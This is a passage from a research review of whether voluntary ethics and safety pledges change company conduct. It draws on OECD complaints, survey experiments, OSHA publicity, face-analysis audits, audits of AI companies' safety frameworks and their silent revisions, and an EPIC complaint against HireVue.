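3. If it accepts the case, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. The company can refuse.
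4. It publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations. Some contact points also say whether the company followed the Guidelines, and some check later what it has done.

The office cannot fine a company or order compensation. Some governments add their own consequences. Canada, for example, can withdraw its trade support abroad from a company that refuses to take part.

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society groups, reported in *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015) that about 14 percent of the 250 complaints communities and campaign groups had filed since 2000 led to some form of remedy. OECD Watch supports complainants and wants stronger contact points, so it has some reason to stress failure. Its count also leaves out companies that changed their behaviour to avoid a complaint. But some companies that provided a remedy may have been responding to a lawsuit or press campaign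 over the same conduct.

The 2023 revision of the Guidelines recommends that companies look for and address harms connected with the technology they develop, sell or use, which gives campaigners a clearer basis for a complaint about AI. Many leading developers are American, and the American contact point has traditionally offered mediation without ruling on whether a company followed the Guidelines. A complainant there could get a meeting and a published statement, but would need an investor, customer or legislator to act on the result.

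### How AI companies differ

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and most of them have signed the main pledges. Potoski and Prakash studied 151 certified facilities and more than 3,500 others, and their results still depended heavily on their model. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves researchers almost no companies outside it for comparison. The AI companies that have not signed are mostly smaller or work under different governments, so they would make a poor comparison group.

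Promises could be easier to enforce when only a few companies make them, because each company can watch the others closely. This may have helped the nuclear institute. But nuclear operators hardly competed with each other, whereas an AI company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

AI products also change too quickly for the methods that work on factories. King and Lenox could follow the same chemicals at the same sites for ten years. An AI company may replace its main model several times in two years. The new model may be safer because of a better training method that signatories and non-signatories both adopt. Or it may be more dangerous because it can do more, even if the company tests it more thoroughly than the last one.

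The most serious problem is probably the lack of an agreed measure of harm. Studies of chemical companies could add up pounds of pollution, weighted by toxicity, because a law required every large factory to report them. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no equivalent total for the harm an AI model does or the risk it creates. Ratings of AI companies therefore rely largely on what the companies publish, such as whether a safety report exists. Publishing such a report is close to the easy kind of compliance on which Global Compact members improved, so a company's rating could rise whether or not its development became safer.

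## Experiments on codes of ethics, broken promises and publicity

Experiments avoid the selection problem that affects the statistical studies. Researchers randomly choose who reads a code of ethics or hears about a broken promise, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. But one experiment usually covers only a single step between a promise and a change in conduct. Some of the best evidence on publicity comes from natural experiments, in which an administrative rule separates similar companies almost as well as random assignment would.

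### Reading a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional computing society, revised its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. The society intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it serves that purpose with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

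Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one, a developer could finish the work by taking code home on a personal hard drive or by staying late at the office.

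McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cheated on them. In response to it, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

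With groups of about 50, the study would more often than not have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. On one question about intellectual property, 71 percent of professionals who saw the code picked a particular answer, compared with 50 percent of those who did not see it. Because McNamara and colleagues ran many tests, they set a stricter threshold than usual for each, and this gap did not meet it. Students showed no similar gap, so it may well have been due to chance. Other questions were too easy for a code to make a difference. On one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office.

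The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, and both may have had some effect. Participants also only stated what they would do, and reading a code once in a questionnaire is different from working for a manager who enforces it. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code, while others found no effect.

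Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students were not randomly assigned to follow the news, and those who did may have cared more about ethics to begin with. Still, they had seen what happened to a company that outsiders caught, which the ACM code does not describe.

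### Whether the public minds a broken promise

Political scientists call the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat abroad and then backing down an audience cost. It is closely related to the hypocrisy cost. Researchers measure it by describing a crisis to survey respondents and randomly varying whether the leader had made the threat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found audience costs across a wide range of conditions. They were larger when the leader had escalated further, and largest among politically active citizens, who are also the most able to punish a leader.

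Trager objects in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz showed these costs exist but did not compare them with the costs of going to war. A leader may accept a drop in approval to avoid a war. An AI company may likewise accept some lost business to avoid the cost of a promised safety test.

Threats of force are also very different from statements of principle. Chilton (2014), in *The Influence of International Human Rights Agreements on Public Opinion*, tested appeals closer to those campaigners make, on the issue of solitary confinement of prisoners. General appeals to human rights did not change respondents' opinions, but references to their country's existing treaty commitments did. This supports Keck and Sikkink's idea that a signature gives activists an argument they would otherwise lack. However, treaties are law, and respondents may have been reacting to their legal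 status rather than to the broken promise.

The Paris Agreement on climate change removes much of this ambiguity, because each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no stated penalty for missing it. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults to imagine a future in which the United States had either joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent or refused to join. All of them read that the agreement specified no legal or economic penalties. They then chose between doing nothing and passing laws that would cut emissions by 25 percent and add $32 a month to household energy bills. Support for the cuts rose from 64 percent without a pledge to 78 percent with one, and it rose among both Republicans and Democrats.

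Some of that 14-point gap may come from Tingley and Tomz's choice of comparison group. Respondents in that group read that the government had openly refused to make a pledge, which could itself have lowered support for action. A government that had said nothing would make a fairer comparison. The questionnaire also told people in the pledge group which policies would violate the pledge. Outside a survey, advocates have to find the violation and get voters to notice it, often while the government disputes it.

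Pledges created new majorities only for moderately expensive policies. Most respondents supported cheap policies with or without a pledge, and most rejected very expensive ones even if the government had promised them. When the government promised too much, support fell for ambitious policies that nevertheless missed the target. When it promised too little, modest policies gained legitimacy and stronger ones lost it. An AI company that promises a minimal test might likewise make that test look sufficient, which would leave critics worse off than if it had promised nothing.

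In later experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz found that criticism from foreign countries also increased Americans' support for honouring the Paris Agreement. The criticism had more effect when a government had partly complied than when it had done nothing, although partial compliers could weaken that effect with a well-chosen reply. If this carries over to companies, one that has published six of ten promised safety reports may be easier to embarrass than one that has published none.

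These surveys measure opinion, which has no consequences for anyone until it reaches someone with power. That is easier with a government, which voters can remove, than with an AI company.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence that publicity changes what companies do comes from American workplace safety. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, standardised its rules on press releases. From then on, regional offices were to publicise a workplace's violations if the resulting penalties reached a cut-off of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. They sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

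Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. A factory with $41,000 in penalties is probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicise the first. Johnson explains that OSHA never announced the cut-off, so employers could not aim to keep their penalties below it. Workplaces just above and just below it also had similar histories of inspections and violations.

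Johnson looked at what happened to the neighbours, meaning other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The calculation has two steps:

1. When a workplace's penalties crossed the cut-off, inspectors later found an average of 0.40 fewer violations at each neighbour they visited.
2. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of one actual release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations.

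Neighbours would otherwise have averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and Johnson's margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. But the improvement was still visible two to three years later, and a smaller one appeared at workplaces up to 50 kilometres away. Serious injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as a single press release, which reaches many employers.

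Johnson found that a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at each inspected workplace within 10 kilometres in counties with strong unions, but had no effect in counties with weak ones. The same split appeared between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, so employers improve safety to avoid those demands.

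OSHA enforces binding law, so managers may have read the news only as a warning that inspectors were active. Two findings suggest this is not the whole explanation. Neighbours fixed about as many violations of rules the publicised workplace had followed as of rules it had broken, so they were not just guessing what inspectors would look for next. Employers in weakly unionised counties did not respond to the news, even though inspectors could fine them too. However, strongly unionised counties differ from others in many ways, and Johnson could not assign unions at random.

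Few AI researchers belong to a union, but the most skilled are hard to replace and can move to a competitor. That may give them similar leverage, at least while they remain scarce.

### Ratings, and who reads them

Ratings publicize good performers as well as bad ones. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied companies whose environmental records an independent agency had graded for socially minded investors. Companies with poor ratings later improved more than others. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving, and the results broadly supported this.

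This design is weaker than Johnson's because the agency did not assign bad grades at random. A company may get a poor rating in an unusually bad year and do better the next year regardless of the rating. Later work on ratings by the same agency, KLD Research & Analytics, suggests that being watched itself affects how companies behave. According to Chicago Booth, Sharkey and Bromley followed companies that KLD began to rate between 2001 and 2004 and found that being rated led companies to cut their toxic emissions, whatever grade they received.

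A good rating can lead a company to behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that companies KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s then let their performance slip. In a sample of 379 companies, charitable giving fell by 25 percent after high marks for philanthropy, according to BYU Marriott (2022). The researchers think a company may not welcome praise for something its audience does not value. An investor who wants an AI company to release products quickly could read a high safety score as a sign that the company is too cautious, and the score would then encourage the company to do less on safety.

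### The face-analysis audit

The best-known test of how publicity affects AI companies is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong on about 1 percent of white men but on as many as 35 percent of darker-skinned women. The audit named the three companies that made the software: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++.

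*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software was wrong on 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, was wrong on 22.5 percent.

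A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that this does not prove the audit caused the improvement. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell whether those companies had also been improving, perhaps more slowly or from a worse start. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, and may have improved more on those than on faces in general. Even so, the public report probably contributed, because the three companies it named fixed the same fault within months, while the two it did not name still had it.

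The repair was also fairly easy. Microsoft described changing its training data and testing practices, which left it with a better product to sell. Giving up sales is harder for a company. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. By then the companies faced nationwide protests over policing as well as researchers' criticism, so those decisions are weak evidence of what an audit can do alone.

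### Adding the promise to the publicity

These experiments suggest that exposure by outsiders changes conduct more than merely reading a text does. The comparison is rough, because the software developers spent a few minutes on imaginary choices, while employers near a publicised workplace had up to three years to respond and had real workers to answer to.

A more important gap is that the evidence from real companies doesn't isolate the effect of a promise. OSHA publicised violations of law, KLD graded environmental records, and *Gender Shades* reported error rates. None of them needed to show that a company had broken its word, so the companies might have responded the same way if they had never published a principle. The survey experiments do isolate the effect of a promise, but they measure only what respondents say they want.

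Researchers could send large customers of AI companies the same evidence that a supplier had skipped a safety test, and tell a random half of them that the supplier had promised to run it. If those told about the promise were more likely to complain or cancel contracts, the difference would measure what the promise added.

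## Audits of what AI companies promised

Most of the direct evidence on AI pledges comes from audits, in which researchers break a promise into items they can check and compare each item with what the company has published. The auditors have no access to a company's staff or internal records, so their scores depend on what the company discloses, which can differ a lot from what it does.

### Scoring the White House pledges

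AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They cover safety testing, information sharing, the security of model weights (the files someone would need to run a copy of the model), rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on major social problems. The text includes no criteria for judging whether a company has kept any of them.

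*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the eight commitments. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats. Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

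A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count, so a company scored zero for work it had not disclosed. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent of them before the team discussed the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement.

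The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four points, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The lowest average for any commitment was 17 percent, for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's detailed results put this average at 23 percent because they include full marks for Palantir, which the introduction lists among the zeros.) The rule on undisclosed work also distorts this score more than any other. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without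 helping anyone steal their weights. That is a fair argument for more disclosure, but the 17 percent average is still not an estimate of how secure the weights are.

Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither received full credit. The eight that do averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to the same government consortium. All 16 also reported what their models can do, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. Companies did best on the least burdensome items, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

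The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this vague mean much.

None of these scores isolates the effect of signing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledge better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. A selection effect could explain both gaps, and the audit can't rule it out because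 it has no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report what they have done for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, so that outsiders can judge whether the pledge changed anything.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul pledge of 2024 was easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, kept a public tracker of the companies' progress.

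A check of only whether Elon Musk's company xAI had published a framework would have recorded a promise kept six months late, missing what changed in the text and whether the company followed it. xAI posted a draft on the day the summit opened and its final framework on 20 August, according to the dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the final version dropped them. In July, between the two versions, xAI released its Grok 4 model, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. It released the model without a model card, the usual report on how a developer tested a model, although it had promised to share its evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions all this as an example of a company not following its own text.

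Stelling and colleagues also name six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A missing document is the easiest kind of breach for advocates to use against a company, as British parliamentarians did when they complained about Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But such pressure had not led Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a framework by mid-2026, more than two years after Seoul.

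### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. They took the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A firm promise such as "we will pause" would score higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider pausing".

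Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18. The scores were low partly because the researchers compared a practice only a few years old with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. To see what AI companies could manage now, the researchers combined the companies' best-scoring passage on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 percent, three times the median.

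The detailed scores matter more for accountability than the ranking. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it is willing to accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and at least half scored zero on having a senior executive responsible for risk. If a company has not said what risk it considers acceptable, critics can call its decision reckless but will struggle to show that it broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

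Rankings depend heavily on what the auditors count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at conduct as well as frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and model cards because those record what a company did once, not what it has promised to keep doing. They acknowledge that a company that promises a lot and does little can therefore outscore a careful one that writes little down. They also disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

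### Measuring silent revisions

A framework that scores 34 percent may change within a month. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the frameworks that the same 12 companies had published, along with nine related documents and any statements the companies had made about their revisions. The Midas Project already logged edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, but Zhu was the first to measure systematically how much companies leave out when they describe their changes.

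The method compares two consecutive versions of a framework in three steps:

1. Match each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one, and list those that have disappeared or are new.
2. Decide whether each change is material. It is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.
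3. Check whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but does not say how it changed, the change is partly announced. If the account does not point to the change at all, it is silent.

Zhu then calculates two rates, which differ in how they treat the partly announced changes:

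strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 in February 2026. In its account of the changes, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The strict omission rate, which counts partly announced changes as omitted, is 67 percent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, is 31 percent (27 of 86).

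| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
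| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Zhu also traced four revisions by xAI, but they have no rate because xAI published no account of any of them.

Three of the changes illustrate the categories. Meta disclosed in its change log that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu counted the change as partly announced. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In the next version, it left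 outside testing to its own discretion and did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its change log.

Long accounts did not help readers much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, mostly explaining why it had made the changes. The reliable remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. California's new law on AI safety frameworks requires companies to justify material changes but not to list them. Anthropic's long explanation would seem to meet that requirement.

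### How much of the change is backsliding

Of the changes Zhu traced from existing commitments, 75 percent (230 of 306) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent document. Zhu counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way but weakened it in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share to 70 percent. Including the 173 new commitments that companies made lowers the original 75 percent to just under half. Whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker depends on how much the new commitments matter, which the count does not measure.

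The 64 percent figure likewise includes more than hidden backsliding. Of the 252 changes that companies did not fully announce, 94 were new commitments and 28 strengthened an old one. The remaining 130 weakened or removed a commitment. They make up a third of all the changes in the table, which is still a lot for an advocate to miss.

Zhu finds that companies announced weakenings less fully than strengthenings. Under the strict definition, which counts a change as silent if the company left it out or described it too generally to show what had happened, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. This fits decoupling. But under the lenient definition, which counts only changes left out altogether, the gap nearly disappears, at 33 and 30 percent. Most of the strict gap therefore comes from companies describing weakenings too vaguely more often. Zhu does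 not infer that anyone meant to deceive, since the people who write a change log may be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the coding. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, produced the first set of judgements. Zhu reviewed about a third of them individually, then had the model repeat the work three times and re-examined every case where a repeat disagreed. These checks lowered the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, because Zhu decided that many changes first marked as silent were partly announced. Such a large drop is a reason for caution about the lenient rate. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but their agreement on whether a change was announced, partly announced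 or silent was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

No other person has independently coded the documents. Anthropic's models also coded Anthropic's own revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes in the table. There is no obvious sign of bias towards the company, because the share of weakenings falls from 75 to 67 percent when Zhu leaves Anthropic out. Zhu has published the documents and the quotation behind each judgement, so the companies and their critics can check the coding.

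The silent rate also depends on the unit counted. A single explanation, such as "we made our safeguards less prescriptive," may cover six separate commitments, and counting each one raises the rate. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead, the strict rate was 49 percent and the lenient rate was 20 percent. The study doesn't compare AI with other industries, so it is unclear whether these rates are unusually high.

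### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic did announce the best-known change in version 3.0. Under version 2.2, if the company had a model that required stronger security than it had put in place, it would not train another model that was equally or more capable. If it found during training that a model required stronger security, it would "pause training" until that security was ready. This promise did not depend on what competitors did.

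Version 3.0 makes such a delay depend on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model similar to a highly capable one of its own, it promises to hold that model back until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Version 3.0 also drops an earlier promise to delete model weights in some circumstances.

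Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and that the whole industry would have to deal with the remaining risks together. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The same article says that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this kind of commitment and now works at Anthropic, thought the pressure on the company was real but had not led it to make unreasonable decisions.

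A serious argument for this is that if one careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, those rivals may end up with the most capable models. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023, and a promise that lapses when rivals catch up will constrain the company least when it is under the most pressure to cut corners. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

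The new wording also makes it harder to hold Anthropic to its promise. Under the old wording, critics would have had to show that Anthropic was training a sufficiently capable model and that the required security was not ready. Now they would also have to show that Anthropic believed it was well ahead, and the company is the main source of evidence on what it believes.

Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to pause before 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing or delaying its work whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the revision. The February 2026 change drew criticism because Anthropic explained it, while few people could have objected to the earlier one unless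 they had compared the two texts.

### The study behind the July 2026 headlines

In July 2026 the American public radio station WBUR reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Its report, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

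Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger levels, and that some made their promises depend on what competitors did. The radio programme's description, "quietly", fits many of the smaller changes that Zhu found, but not Anthropic's 14,000-word explanation or the line in Meta's change log.

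Besides frameworks, the index covers lobbying, safety incidents, whistleblower protection and military work, and it concludes that what companies say is an unreliable guide to what they do. This breadth makes it more informative about conduct than an audit of wording alone, but also more dependent on opinion. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies can also gain credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

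The grades also suggest that a company may lose little by withdrawing a promise. The experts criticised the change to Anthropic's pause commitment, and the index recommends that the company reverse it. Yet Anthropic still had the best grade for its safety framework, a B-, and its overall grade was C+, the same as in the previous edition, which came out before the change. Because the overall grade covers many things at once, an investor or job applicant who looked only at that grade would not have known about the change. A separate mark for promises kept or dropped since the last edition would make withdrawals easier to notice.

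The Future of Life Institute reported that by the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. They would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms others could verify. Neither said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. A company cannot break such a promise by acting alone, so advocates can cite it to support a treaty or law but can hardly accuse a company of violating it.

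### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is meant to supply the independent checks that earlier pledges lacked. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the audits will be both internal and external. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

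The accord has no penalty and sets no deadline for the first audit. Basu sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. If companies believe that, they have a reason to carry out the audits properly, much as the threat of regulation gave chemical companies a reason to join voluntary programmes in the 1990s.

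Wang and colleagues, who audited the 2023 pledges, recommended that commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify what happened. The accord does poorly on all three. Its promise of external audits is imprecise without a standard for the auditor to apply. The same text covers Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its models. If an auditor reports only to the company's board, the public will learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

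External audits could nevertheless produce evidence that none of the scorecards contains. An auditor inside a company could check whether it ran the tests it described and whether its security matches its policy. The auditor could also find out whether the company did much of the undisclosed work for which Wang and colleagues gave it zeros. But the chemical industry's experience with outside auditors was disappointing. They checked for management systems and not for results, and an AI audit would repeat that mistake if it confirmed only that a company has a risk committee.

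It will also be hard to tell what the accord changes. Anthropic's framework already committed it to third-party audits before September 2026, so an Anthropic audit in 2027 would comply with the accord but be weak evidence of its effect. An outside audit of xAI, which the Future of Life Institute gave a failing grade in July, would be more informative. The institute publishes its index twice a year and keeps most of the indicators the same, and the July edition covers five of the six signatories shortly before they signed. Researchers could compare that edition with later ones, and compare the signatories' changes with those at companies that did not sign, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. But those companies make a poor comparison group, and new laws in California and the European Union began to affect the signatories at about the same time, so an improvement after September 2026 could come from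 the accord or from those laws.

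## Case reports: advocates using principles against companies

Auditors can establish that a company broke a promise, but they usually stop there. Case reports describe what happened after somebody complained. Four cases, one about HireVue, two about Google and one about Microsoft, are documented well enough to examine what the promise was, who invoked it, who had the power to act, what changed, and what else could explain the change.

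### HireVue and the OECD AI Principles

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software that records job interviews and scores the candidates. It had about 700 employers as customers in 2019. HireVue attributed 10 to 30 percent of a candidate's score to facial expressions, according to *In re HireVue*, a case page kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit.

EPIC used the OECD AI Principles against HireVue, although the company had never promised to follow them. The United States government had endorsed the principles. Under the principles, those who build or use AI should let people understand and challenge the decisions it makes about them.

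On 6 November 2019 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, to investigate HireVue. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) makes two main claims. The first is that HireVue deceived candidates. It told them that it did not use facial recognition, but the FTC's definition of that term includes software that predicts emotions from a face. HireVue could have replied that its full sentence ended with "for identity recognition purposes", and that it did not use faces to identify anyone.

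EPIC's second claim, unfairness, relied on the OECD Principles. American law lets the FTC consider "established public policies" when it decides whether a business practice is unfair. EPIC argued that the Principles were such a policy because the government had endorsed them, and that HireVue violated them because candidates could not understand or challenge their scores. This was an ingenious way to use a government's nonbinding promise against a company, but it was unlikely to succeed because the same law bars the FTC from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

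The FTC, HireVue's customers and state legislators all had the power to act. HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. EPIC (2021) welcomed the news without mentioning any action by the FTC, and objected that HireVue would still analyse candidates' speech, intonation and behaviour.

According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020, four months after the complaint and ten months before the announcement. If HireVue had mainly wanted to quiet its critics, it would have had good reason to tell them sooner, though it may have been waiting for the outside audit that it published the day it announced the change.

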